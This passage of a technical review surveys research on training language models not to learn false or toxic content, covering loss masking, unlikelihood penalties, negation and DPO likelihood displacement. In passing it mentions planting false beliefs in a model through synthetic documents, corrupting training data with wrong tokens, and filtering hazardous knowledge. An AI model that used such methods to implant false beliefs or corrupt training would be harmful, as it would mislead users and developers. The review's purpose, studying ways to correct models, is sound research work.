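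Masking also handled larger amounts of toxic text better than ordinary training or the unlikelihood version. In shorter runs of 1 billion tokens, the team varied this amount from 20 to 320 million tokens. As it grew, the masked model kept getting better at recognizing toxic text, and its toxic output rose somewhat, but much more slowly than under ordinary training. That rise could have come from toxic sentences that the classifier missed, or from the model learning from harmless sentences written in the same hostile style. The unlikelihood version balanced recognition against toxic output well only with small amounts. Each of these runs used a single random seed.

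The tests of toxic output were fairly undemanding. The models always generated the most probable next token, a setting Kosireddy and Lucas avoided because it can hide text that a model would produce only occasionally. Wang and colleagues leave resistance to deliberate attacks for future work.

### Authors the model can describe but not name

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues finetuned the same model on facts about invented authors. They had copyright in mind, because a developer might want a model to know about a work without reproducing it. They trained only on the answers from TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers, and marked the authors' names as risky. They then asked the model the questions, counted the replies that contained any invented author's first or last name, and had GPT-4o judge whether the facts were right.

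| Training | Replies containing a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked names | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood on names | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model had no information about these authors, and it used their names so often because it copied them from the questions. The SLUNG models instead used pronouns or dropped the subject. When asked what Roshni Rahman is best known for, the masked model began its reply with "She", while the ordinarily trained model began with the full name. Both replies gave the right genre.

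Models that avoided the names gave about a quarter fewer fully correct answers with masking and about a fifth fewer with unlikelihood. The difference between the two SLUNG versions is well within the variation across three training runs.

The rest of the training text probably lowered the rate at which the model copied names. The loss applied only where the correct next word was not a name, so the model learned how to begin an answer only from answers that began with another word, such as "She". Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to write a word is enough to discourage a model from writing it, but removing the incentive alone should have left the rate near its original 57.5%.

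Likewise, masking "450°F" in a false claim wouldn't teach the model the right temperature. The model would have to learn it from the unmasked text or already know it.

### What the unmasked text leaves to learn

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used loss masking for the opposite purpose. They wanted models that knew as little as possible about medicine, which stood in for dangerous subjects. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch. In one version they masked the loss on medical tokens, and in another they also replaced each of those tokens with a "hidden" marker, so the model could not read them either.

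On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored about as well as chance, with little or no loss in other subjects. Rathi and Radford thus prevented understanding with the same method that Wang and colleagues used to preserve it. The results probably differed because of which text remained in the loss. Rathi and Radford masked whole stretches of medical text, which left few words that a model could predict better by understanding medicine. In the experiment with invented authors, nearly all the text around the masked names was about the people named.

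The masked model still learned something from reading the medical text. Rathi and Radford found that, among their largest models, the one with hidden tokens needed finetuning on about four times as much medical text as the masked one to match an unfiltered model.

Rathi and Radford also found that a probe could tell medical from non-medical words almost as well in the filtered models as in an unfiltered one, but did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. They suspect that the filtered models mainly learn to separate words they were trained to predict from words they weren't. A probe for toxicity could pick up the same distinction, so good recognition doesn't necessarily mean that a model understands what is wrong with a comment. This can't fully explain the SLUNG results, though, because the original OLMo had been trained on hardly any toxic text and did worst on the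 probe.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, showed that masking can also leave harm in place. They replaced about a tenth of the tokens in ordinary text with wrong but plausible ones, trained models on the result, and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. Masking the loss at exactly the altered positions undid none of the damage. One masked model did as well as its unmasked counterpart, and the other did slightly worse, perhaps because the mask also removed a tenth of the training signal. Most of the harm came from learning to predict later words from the wrong ones, which masking doesn't prevent. Keeping the loss and instead adding an input signal that marked each altered token as unreliable undid about 40% of the damage.

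The experiment used scattered wrong words and measured general prediction, so it doesn't directly test belief. But it shows why the text after a masked falsehood matters. If a trainer masked only the sentences that state the false claim in Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents, the model would still learn all the claim's consequences and could well infer the claim from them. If a refutation follows the claim instead, the model learns from the later words what the trainer wants it to learn.

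It is also uncertain whether a model can fully understand something it never practises producing. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained models to answer hazardous biology questions when a special token was present and to refuse them without it. On 166 largely harmless virology questions, a model that had learned only the refusals refused 97, while the model that had also learned the answers refused 33. Across 24 runs, models that retained more of the hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a correlation of 0.54. Lee and colleagues didn't test a model that had read the answers with the loss masked, so we don't know whether reading alone would have been enough.

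### Masked errors and trained corrections

Wang and colleagues' experiments used insults and the authors' names rather than false statements, so they don't show whether a model that reads a masked false claim and learns to predict its refutation will come to disbelieve the claim. A few other studies have trained models on errors followed by corrections.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on computer-generated maths problems in which a wrong step often came just before the right one. Even with errors inserted at about half of the steps, the models rarely wrote wrong steps. They also solved more problems than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. Masking the errors was unnecessary.

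This seems to contradict Enkhbayar's result, in which a model copied vulnerable code despite the warnings around it. But in the maths problems the correct step always followed the error, and the errors probably varied enough that no single wrong step became likely. In Enkhbayar's examples, the flawed code was the answer. A specific false claim repeated across many documents is more like the flawed code than the maths errors.

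Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, came closer to the missing test, using trivia questions. In each training text, the model answers a question, answers a related question written to check that answer, and then tries the original question again. The text then includes a judgement of whether the two attempts agree, and if they don't, the model declines to answer. The team kept a text only if the first answer was right and the attempts were judged to agree, or the first answer was wrong and they were judged to disagree. They trained eight models with the usual loss on the whole text, and again with the wrong answers left out of the loss but still visible to the model.

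Masking increased the share of questions answered correctly in all eight models, but it also increased the share answered wrongly in five of them. Wrong answers rose from 6.7% to 14.1% in Gemma-3-4B, for example, while they fell from 14.9% to 12.4% in Llama-3.2-3B. Masking seems mainly to have made the models answer more often. Altinisik and colleagues argue instead that training on the unmasked errors reinforced them. If that were the main effect, the models trained without masking should generally have given more wrong answers, but most gave fewer.

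The benefit may have been small partly because each model had written its own wrong answers and so, as with inoculation prompting, had little left to learn from training on them. The text also ended with the model declining to answer rather than stating the truth, which trains a model to avoid answering. The scores count answers and abstentions but don't test whether a model disbelieves anything.

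A model may also learn to attempt corrections without getting better at them. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers altered a model's activations to push it off topic, and trained it on examples in which it caught itself and returned to the question, with the off-topic part masked. The more such examples they used, the more often the model tried to correct itself, but its attempts succeeded no more often than before. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or whether the continued interference with its activations limited it.

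### A test with masked false claims

A direct test could start from documents that state a false claim, refute it and give the true version. Some of the claims should concern events after the model's training data ended, so that it couldn't already know the truth. Researchers would train four copies of one model:

1. The first copy has the usual loss on the whole document.
2. The second reads the same document with the claim masked.
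3. The third sees a placeholder where the claim was.
4. The fourth trains only on the true version.

Comparing the first two copies would show whether training a model to write the claim does harm when a refutation follows. Comparing the second and third would show whether reading the claim helps. All four copies would need the belief tests that Slocum and colleagues used, including practical tasks and debate, as well as a count of refusals. The training set should also include true claims that the text then confirms, or the models might learn to reject any claim put to them.

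The second copy should do well when a user brings up the rumour, because the training loss rewards predicting a refutation after the claim. An ordinary question about baking doesn't contain the claim, so the copy's answer depends on how far it generalizes from the refutations, as with the disclaimers. Adding documents that give the right temperature without mentioning the wrong one would help with such questions, but a trainer would have to add them for all four copies to keep the comparison fair.

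The mask also has to cover every repetition of the false claim, since a single unmasked one would put the claim back into the loss. Refutations tend to restate what they refute, as in "It is a myth that cakes bake best at 450°F". The label may need a mask too, since Enkhbayar's model learned to copy the warnings. O'Brien and colleagues masked the loss on their "quarantine" token, so the model learned to respond to the token but not to write it. Before the finetuning on risky advice, a copy trained without this mask behaved just as well, but afterward it was markedly less safe. The team doesn't know why the mask made such a difference.

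### Finding the words to mask

Trainers know where the false claims are in documents they write themselves, but they depend on a classifier to mark text from the web. Wang and colleagues used different programs to mark the training text and to judge the output, which avoids a weakness in Korbak and colleagues' comparison. But they still applied the usual loss to any toxic sentence their classifier missed, which trained the model to write it.

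Rathi and Radford measured the effect of such mistakes by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold so that the classifier marks more text can compensate if the language model is large enough, but the model then learns less of what it should. Their best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens.

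A classifier for falsehoods would have to check facts, because wording alone doesn't reveal a false claim. It would also have to catch paraphrases and passages that take a claim for granted. *Surprise Masking* (2026) describes a method that needs no content classifier and instead masks the spans that a model predicts poorly. This suits private data such as phone numbers, although the paper warns that the method doesn't formally guarantee privacy, because masked words remain visible as context. The method suits falsehoods less well, because a model can predict a plausible false claim fairly easily. It would therefore tend to miss the same kind of claim that Slocum and colleagues' disclaimers failed to stop.

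## Unlikelihood losses in dialogue and on negated facts

Masking a false claim keeps the training loss from rewarding a model for writing it, but doesn't directly make the claim less probable. A trainer can use the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), to lower its probability. Korbak and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tried this loss on toxic text, among other things. Other researchers have applied it to replies that contradict the conversation and to negated facts, which are closer to false claims.

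### The push against a penalised word

Take the first section's example of four possible answers, and suppose the trainer penalises A, the false claim, with −log(1 − p), where p is A's probability. This loss rises with p at a rate of 1/(1 − p). Under softmax, p rises with A's own logit at a rate of p(1 − p), and falls as the logit of another answer i rises, at a rate of p · pᵢ. Multiplying these rates and reversing the sign, since training moves the logits in the direction that lowers the loss, gives

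push on A = −p

push on any other answer i = +p · pᵢ / (1 − p).

For B, this is 0.20 × 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.125. The last column below again shows the probabilities after one step with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Answer | Probability before | Push on the logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the false claim | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.195 |
| B, the truth | 0.50 | +0.125 | 0.504 |
| C, another falsehood | 0.25 | +0.0625 | 0.251 |
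| D, a remaining answer | 0.05 | +0.0125 | 0.050 |

Next-token training on A pushed its logit up by 0.80, four times as much as the penalty pushes it down. The penalty also weakens as A's probability falls, and at a probability of 0.02 it pushes the logit down by only 0.02. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026), a paper on translating sentences into a formal language, states the general rule that the sizes of the pushes on all the logits add up to twice the penalised probability, which makes 0.40 when A's probability is 0.20.

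Because of this fading, the penalty has little effect on the model once A is rare. Reversing the next-token loss would also make A less likely, but its push of 1 − p grows as A becomes rarer. The fading also means that a few unpenalised repetitions of the claim can keep A's probability from falling to near zero. If A is a normal training target once for every nine times it is penalised in the same context, the upward push of 1 − p balances the downward push of 9p at p = 0.10, and A's probability settles there.

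The penalty also contains no information about which of the other answers is right. In the example, B gains the most only because it started with a higher probability. If the model had started with 0.50 on C and 0.25 on B, the same penalty would mainly have strengthened C, an instance of the squeezing effect.

*Structural Automata* uses a version of the unlikelihood loss that penalises several rejected answers at once, −log(1 − m), where m is their total probability. Suppose the only possible answers are A, B, C and D, and B is correct. If the trainer rejects A, C and D, then 1 − m is the probability of B, and the loss is the ordinary next-token loss on B. Penalising falsehoods can therefore teach a model the right answer, but only if the trainer has ruled out all the wrong ones.

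### An objective designed to stop repetition

Welleck and colleagues developed the unlikelihood loss to reduce repetition, a common problem in language models of the time, rather than to make models more truthful. When a model trained on Wikipedia articles continued a passage by always choosing the most probable word, 44% of the four-word sequences it wrote were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text.

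The team kept the next-token loss on the real next word and added a penalty on words that had already appeared in the passage. They then had the model write continuations and penalised the words in any sequence it repeated. With both penalties, repeats fell to 5.8%, and perplexity on ordinary text rose slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7.

The loss suits this problem well because a program can find repetitions in text on any subject, and real text supplies the right next word. In the four-answer example, adding the next-token loss on B would raise B's logit by 0.50, on top of the 0.125 from the penalty. Penalising the model's own writing also helps, because the model tends to give high probabilities to the words it generates, and the penalty pushes a word down most strongly when its probability is high.

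One of their control experiments shows why a drop in unwanted output is hard to interpret. The team penalised a random tenth of the words the model wrote, instead of repeated sequences. Repeats still fell from 43% to 25%, compared with 13% when the penalty targeted repetitions. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on identifying the problem words for the model.

### Replies that contradict the conversation

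Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the loss to statements that are wrong in their context. They took examples of things a speaker shouldn't say from Dialogue NLI, a set of sentence pairs from conversations in which people played assigned characters. The labels show whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, a speaker who has said "I don't like running" would contradict themselves by saying "I love running."

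The team started from a model they had pretrained on Reddit discussions. They trained it with the next-token loss on the consistent and neutral pairs, and with the unlikelihood loss on every token of the second sentence in about 110,000 contradictory pairs. They then measured the perplexity of different kinds of reply, which is higher when the model assigns a reply a lower probability. They also recorded whether the model assigned a higher probability to a neutral reply or a contradictory one. They ran these tests with a single sentence as context and with a full conversation.

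| Measure | One sentence, ordinary training | One sentence, with penalty | Full conversation, ordinary training | Full conversation, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of contradictions | 12.5 | 248.9 | 35.9 | 63.5 |
| Perplexity of neutral replies | 36.7 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| Neutral reply more likely than contradiction | 18% | 78% | 37% | 70% |
| Perplexity of ordinary dialogue | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.8 |

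After ordinary training, the model usually assigned a higher probability to a contradiction than to a neutral reply. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to word overlap, since a contradiction often repeats much of the sentence it contradicts. The penalty reversed the preference with little harm to ordinary dialogue. In the one-sentence test, it also made neutral replies slightly less likely, so the improvement came entirely from making contradictions less likely. The effect on contradictions was much smaller in full conversations.

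Some examples show that the model had learned to make its predictions depend on whether a speaker's earlier sentence contained "not", rather than only to avoid particular sentences. After a speaker said "I do not like running though", the perplexity of "I love running" rose from 25.5 with ordinary training to 226.9 with the penalty, while that of "I despise running" fell from 29.9 to 9.4. When the speaker said "I do like running though", the results reversed: "I love running" fell to 3.1 and "I despise running" rose to 247.1.

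The training data would encourage this, because a reply that contradicts one conversation can be consistent with another. A model that lowered the probability of "I love running" everywhere would do badly on conversations with keen runners. Slocum and colleagues' disclaimed documents gave their model no similar reason to use the context.

However, the model with ordinary training had learned from Reddit and another set of conversations but not from the consistent pairs in Dialogue NLI. Those pairs may account for part of the improvement, although it is hard to see how they alone could have made contradictions so unlikely. Li and colleagues also scored replies they supplied rather than counting contradictions in replies the model wrote. The experiment tested consistency with a conversation rather than belief about the world, since "I love running" is not false in general.

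### Penalising a sentence for one false word

Li and colleagues penalised every word of a contradictory reply, even if only one word made it contradictory. Applied to a false claim, this method can penalise other words more than the false one. In "Cakes bake best at 450°F", only the number is false. Suppose that, given the words before each token, the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "at", 0.05 to "450" and 0.95 to "°F". The loss pushes against each token with a strength equal to its probability, so it pushes 18 times as hard against "at" as against "450".

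The true sentence, "Cakes bake best at 350°F", has the same "at" in the same place. If the trainer applies the next-token loss to the true sentence and the penalty to the false one, with equal weight, "at" gets an upward push of 0.10 and a downward push of 0.90. These balance only when the probability of "at" has fallen to 0.50. Wang and colleagues may have met a similar problem when they penalised whole toxic sentences and the model learned less about predicting harmless Reddit text.

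Li and colleagues' measurements can't show how serious this was in their model, because perplexity averages over the tokens of a sentence. The increase from 25.5 to 226.9 for "I love running" means that the average token became about nine times less likely. Assuming the sentence has four tokens, counting the full stop, perplexity would rise by the same amount if "love" became about 6,000 times less likely and the other tokens didn't change. The small rise in the perplexity of ordinary dialogue suggests that any general damage was limited.

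A trainer can avoid the problem by penalising only the wrong word. Noji and Takamura (2020), in *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples*, did this for grammatical errors, such as "laughs" after "the authors". They also tried margin losses, which require the correct version to be more probable than the incorrect one by a set amount. For the cake claim, a margin loss would compare "350" with "450" directly, so the trainer would have to supply the correct number. The words that both sentences share up to that point would cancel out.

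Many false claims are not false because of any one word. For example, Slocum and colleagues planted the claim that Western intelligence agencies invented the Berlin Wall. Penalising any one of "Western", "invented" or "Berlin" would also discourage some true sentences.

### Teaching BERT what "not" rules out

Negated sentences make it easier to choose the word to penalize. Because the capital of Cuba is Havana, "Havana" is the wrong way to finish "The capital of Cuba is not". Early language models often finished it that way. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) tested BERT, a model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. After "A robin is a", BERT gave the true ending "bird" a higher probability than the false ending "tree", and it favored the true ending in every other sentence of this form. After "A robin is not a", it still gave "bird" the higher probability, and it favored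 the false ending in every negated sentence of this kind.

BERT did much better on a few sentences that people might say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very" followed by "easy" or "difficult". Ettinger suggests that such statements were more common in BERT's training data. A model trained to predict words uses whatever clues help it do so, and "not" often helps little, since there are countless things that a robin is not.

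Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, used the unlikelihood loss to train BERT on negated sentences from Wikipedia. Their program negated each sentence using grammatical rules, turning "Humans have a rational soul" into "Humans do not have a rational soul". It then blanked out one word, here "soul", and the loss penalised BERT for predicting that word.

The negation of an arbitrary sentence isn't necessarily false, so the program put the original sentence before it as a reference. If the first sentence says that humans have a rational soul, then "soul" is the wrong word for the blank in the negated sentence. The team also trained BERT to keep its original predictions on ordinary Wikipedia sentences and when the second sentence was an exact copy of the first. Without these examples, BERT might have learned to avoid repeating words even when the second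 sentence wasn't negated.

They tested the model on LAMA, a collection of facts, each with a blank to fill in, and on a version in which other researchers negated each fact. An error on the negated version means BERT's top answer was the one that "not" rules out. The table shows averages over the four parts of the collection.

| Model | Errors on negated facts | Correct answers on original facts |
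|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 9.0% | 17.1% |
| Trained only to keep its predictions | 8.0% | 17.2% |
| Penalty, with the reference sentence | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Penalty, without the reference sentence | 8.1% | 17.3% |

The penalty cut the error rate to about 4% without making BERT worse at the original facts. The control in the second row shows that the extra training alone would have lowered the error rate only a little. But the error rates are low partly because BERT got just 17% of the original facts right, and it could generally make this mistake only if it knew the answer. As a share of the facts it got right, the errors fell from roughly 53% to 23%. On T-REx, the part of the collection where BERT knew the most, the error rate was still 11.9% after training, equivalent to about two-fifths of the facts it answered correctly.

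Some of the new answers also show that the loss doesn't specify what the model should say instead. Asked who does not develop iOS, the trained model ranked Microsoft first and Apple third, as the team wanted. For "Charles Nodier did not die in", it replaced "Paris" with "vain", which counts as a success because the only requirement was to avoid "Paris".

The last row of the table matters most for denials in training data. When Hosseini and colleagues penalised words in negated sentences without giving the model the original sentence, the model did no better than the control. They expected this because the negated sentence might not be false. A weaker penalty may also explain the result. When BERT had the original sentence, it could copy "soul" into the blank with high confidence, so the penalty was strong. Without that sentence, "soul" may have been only one of many possible words, and the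 penalty on an improbable word is weak.

The method also failed on a larger version of BERT. The error rate did not fall at the original learning rate. At ten times that learning rate, it fell from 9.2% to 7.7%, but correct answers on the original facts dropped from 19.4% to 15.7%. The team had to use smaller batches for this model and thought better settings might help.

Further training may also weaken the penalty's effect. The team finetuned the smaller model on three sets of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. On the smallest set, earlier training with the penalty raised accuracy on questions containing negation from 65% to 74%. On the two larger sets, the gain was under two points, perhaps because the longer finetuning erased what BERT had learned about negation.

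### Recent models still repeat the denied answer

Modern language models are far more capable than BERT but still make this kind of mistake. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would have been an acceptable answer to the second question. Their 105,048 question pairs also covered logical reasoning and images, and the negated questions used "never" and "by no means" as well as "not".

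When the models had answered the original question correctly, they repeated that answer to the negated one in 37 to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. When the models changed their answer, they nearly always named something of the right kind, such as another city.

The more confident a model was in its original answer, the more likely it was to repeat it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how the models process "not". In Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, some components retrieve the original answer, and "not" makes them less active. This may not be enough to suppress an answer with strong support. Other components promote a default answer of the same kind, such as "Paris". If the original answer is also that default, the model tends to repeat it.

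Some of these failures may come from how unusual the questions are rather than from misunderstanding. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake. The team used a model to check that the questions were grammatical and clear, but instructed it not to reject any for being unusual. Ettinger's results with natural sentences also suggest that models handle negation better where people normally use it.

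### A target that depends on confidence

Yoon and colleagues designed a training objective that makes a larger correction when the model is more confident in the answer it should avoid. They call it Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. It starts with the logits that the untrained model gives to the first token of its answer, with and without the "not", and extends the change between them:

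target = plain + β · (negated − plain).

When β is 1, the target is the model's existing response to the negated question. A larger β exaggerates the effect that "not" already has on that response. ALiT uses the smallest β, capped at 20, for which some other token scores above the original answer by as much as the original answer scored above the second-ranked token on the plain question.

Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 4 on the plain question and "Paris" has 1. Adding "not" moves them to 3 and 2, so Madrid still leads. With β = 3, the target becomes 1 for Madrid and 4 for Paris, which puts Paris ahead. If Madrid's logit had been only 2 on the plain question, the same shift would have put Paris ahead with β = 1.

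The model then trains to match these target probabilities. Another term in the loss keeps the model's answers to the plain questions close to its original ones. Unlike the unlikelihood loss, this method includes an alternative in the target, taken from the model's own preferences rather than from the trainer.

The team trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs of questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and compared ALiT with three other methods. All of them used the same term to preserve plain answers. The other methods were the unlikelihood loss on the original answer; ordinary supervised training on a different answer of the same kind, borrowed from another question; and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on a preferred answer and a rejected one. The first two columns of figures below are for new PopQA questions, and the last is the average score on four tests of general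 ability.

| Training | Answer changed under negation | New answers of the right kind | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 78.04% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 99.9% | 77.68% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 54.0% | 77.95% |
| Supervised, with another answer | 96.8% | 100.0% | 76.98% |
| DPO | 100.0% | 42.8% | 77.36% |

The unlikelihood loss almost eliminated repetition, but nearly half of the new answers were not of the right kind. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of questions on which a model changed its answer to one of the right kind. This share was 54% after unlikelihood training, slightly below the 58% for the untrained model, and 96% after ALiT. On the five other sets of questions, which were not used in training, the shares were 52% for unlikelihood, 45% for the untrained model and 83% for ALiT.

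Supervised training did about as well as ALiT on this measure, but it did so by repeating the same answers. On PopQA, the most common answer in each category made up 92% of the model's replies to negated questions. When that answer was the one to avoid, supervised training made the model worse, cutting the rate of changed answers from 34% to 19%.

ALiT raised that rate to 40%, so most of the hardest cases remained unsolved. For the other questions, where the favourite differed from the original answer, the rate after ALiT was 67%. These two rates can't average out to the 85 to 97% the paper reports overall, so they may come from a different run or a different selection of questions.

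Yoon and colleagues say that ALiT harms general ability less than standard finetuning methods do. It did less harm than supervised training and DPO, but unlikelihood training did even less, lowering scores by 0.09 points compared with 0.36 for ALiT. This is partly because the unlikelihood model improved at following instructions, which made up for a slightly larger drop on academic questions. The team also gave the unlikelihood loss a weight of only 0.01, compared with 1 for each of the other methods, and a larger weight might have done more damage. Differences this small could also be due to chance.

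### Reading a denial and learning from one

In these tests of negated facts, the "not" is in the prompt. To pass, the model has to use the denial to avoid the denied answer in that one reply. This doesn't show what it would learn from denials in its training data. To test that, researchers would train a model on sentences denying a claim it would otherwise affirm, then ask about the subject in a prompt that contains no denial.

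The training in these studies worked against such a change. Hosseini and colleagues trained BERT to keep its predictions for sentences without "not", and Yoon and colleagues gave the term that preserved plain answers four times the weight of the ALiT loss. This suited their purpose, because Madrid is the capital of Spain and the model should keep giving that answer. To correct a false belief, however, a trainer needs to change the model's answer to the plain question.

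Slocum and colleagues' results with disclaimers also suggest that a model can understand a denial without learning from it, so teaching a model to read "not" more reliably might not help.

Penalising the false claim itself might do more. If a trainer penalised the claim after a warning, and the effect spread to the same question asked without the warning, as it seems to with the next-token loss, the model would become less likely to repeat the claim in its answer rather than more likely.

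But the model would also become less likely to state the claim after a warning, which it has to do to explain a myth. And when asked the question directly, it would still give whichever other answer was already most likely. For an event after the model's original training data ended, that answer could easily be another falsehood.

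## Preference pairs and penalties on wrong answers

A trainer who knows the right answer can train the model on the contrast between the right and wrong answers, rather than only penalising the wrong one. A popular method for this is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Developers use it to make chat models more helpful and to teach them to refuse dangerous requests. But its loss depends only on how likely the right answer is relative to the wrong one, so training can lower the loss while making both answers less likely.

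### A loss on the gap between two answers

Each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the DPO loss as

−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻))]).

Here π is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and π_ref is its probability under a reference model, usually a copy from before DPO began. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β scales the gap, and a larger β tends to keep the model closer to the reference. (Negative preference optimization, or NPO, an unlearning method, keeps only the rejected half of this loss.)

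Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.40 on the preferred answer, 0.40 on the rejected one and 0.20 on everything else. It is still identical to the reference model, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.693. Training then lowers the preferred answer to 0.10 and the rejected one to 0.001. The preferred answer is now 4 times less likely and the rejected one 400 times less likely, so the bracket is log 100, or about 4.6. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.489. The probability of everything else has risen from 0.20 to 0.899.

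The loss would be the same if the preferred answer's probability had doubled to 0.80 and the rejected answer's had fallen to 0.008. The trainer wants this outcome, but the formula does not favour it.

Training can produce the bad outcome because the same weights affect many logits. In the first section's example of four answers, suppose that B, the truth, is preferred and A, the false claim, is rejected. If training could change each logit separately, DPO would raise B's logit and lower A's by equal amounts and leave those of C and D alone, so B would always become more likely. In a real model, a change that separates A from B also changes the logits of other answers.

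Several groups noticed in 2024 that the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer often fall during DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and investigates where the lost probability goes.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues began with the simplest case they could construct. They asked the model whether it agreed with a given statement, and chose a preferred and a rejected answer of one token each. After ordinary finetuning on the preferred answers, they trained the model with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

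| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred answer | Some answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" |

The shift in the last row is harmless because the probability went to another way of writing "Yes". In the other three rows, some of the probability went to answers with a different or opposite meaning. The preferred answer's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run.

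Razin and colleagues trace displacement to how a model computes logits. Each token has a list of weights, called an unembedding vector. The model multiplies these weights by the activations of its last layer and adds up the results to get the token's logit. When DPO trains the model to prefer one token to another, it moves the activations towards the difference between the two tokens' vectors. This also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points in that direction. Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, long answers or conflicts between training examples, but none of these can explain why it occurs with one prompt and two single-token answers.

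Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector were a single number for how affirmative a word is, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives +1, the direction of "Yes". If training raises the activation by 1, the logit of "Yes" rises by 1, that of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Never" falls by 2. If the probabilities start at 0.30 for "Yes", 0.60 for "No" and 0.10 for "Never", they end at 0.78, 0.21 and 0.01. The logit gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, which lowers the loss, but the model now usually outputs "Yes".

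### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The same thing can happen with full-length answers. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a safety test. For each request, they had each model write two answers and used another model to label each answer as a refusal or not. They always preferred a refusal to an answer that complied. When both answers were of the same type, they used a reward model, which scores the quality of answers, to choose the better one.

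After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training requests had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on requests held back for testing. Refusal training can require balancing refusal against helpfulness, but refusal was the only goal of this training.

The models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of them both answers were refusals. The training therefore consisted largely of preferring one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". But training only on these pairs, or only on pairs in which both answers complied, lowered refusal rates as training on the full dataset had.

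To find the harmful pairs in advance, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from their theory. Let S⁺ be the sum of the last-layer activations over all positions in the preferred answer, and S⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺,

where the dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer.

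They tested the score on two general preference datasets by training models on 512-pair groups with different scores. On one of these, UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement in every model tested, and the preferred answers in the lowest-scoring groups became more likely. Similarity in wording, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement.

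The team then trained the two chat models on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding a next-token loss on the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. The main drawback of filtering is the lost data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower scores, so a trainer might get some of the benefit by using only such pairs.

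These experiments tested agreement and refusal, not facts. A correction pair such as "Cakes bake best at 350°F" and "Cakes bake best at 450°F" resembles the single-token case, because the words before the number are identical and cancel out of the gap. The loss and the gap could both improve while the model shifts probability to a third temperature, so a trainer using such pairs should check that the probability of "350" itself has risen.

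### Pushing down an unlikely answer

Ren and Sutherland describe another way DPO can fail, which they call the squeezing effect. It occurs when training lowers the probability of an answer that was already unlikely. Most of the lost probability goes to the answer that was already most likely, and other answers can lose probability too.

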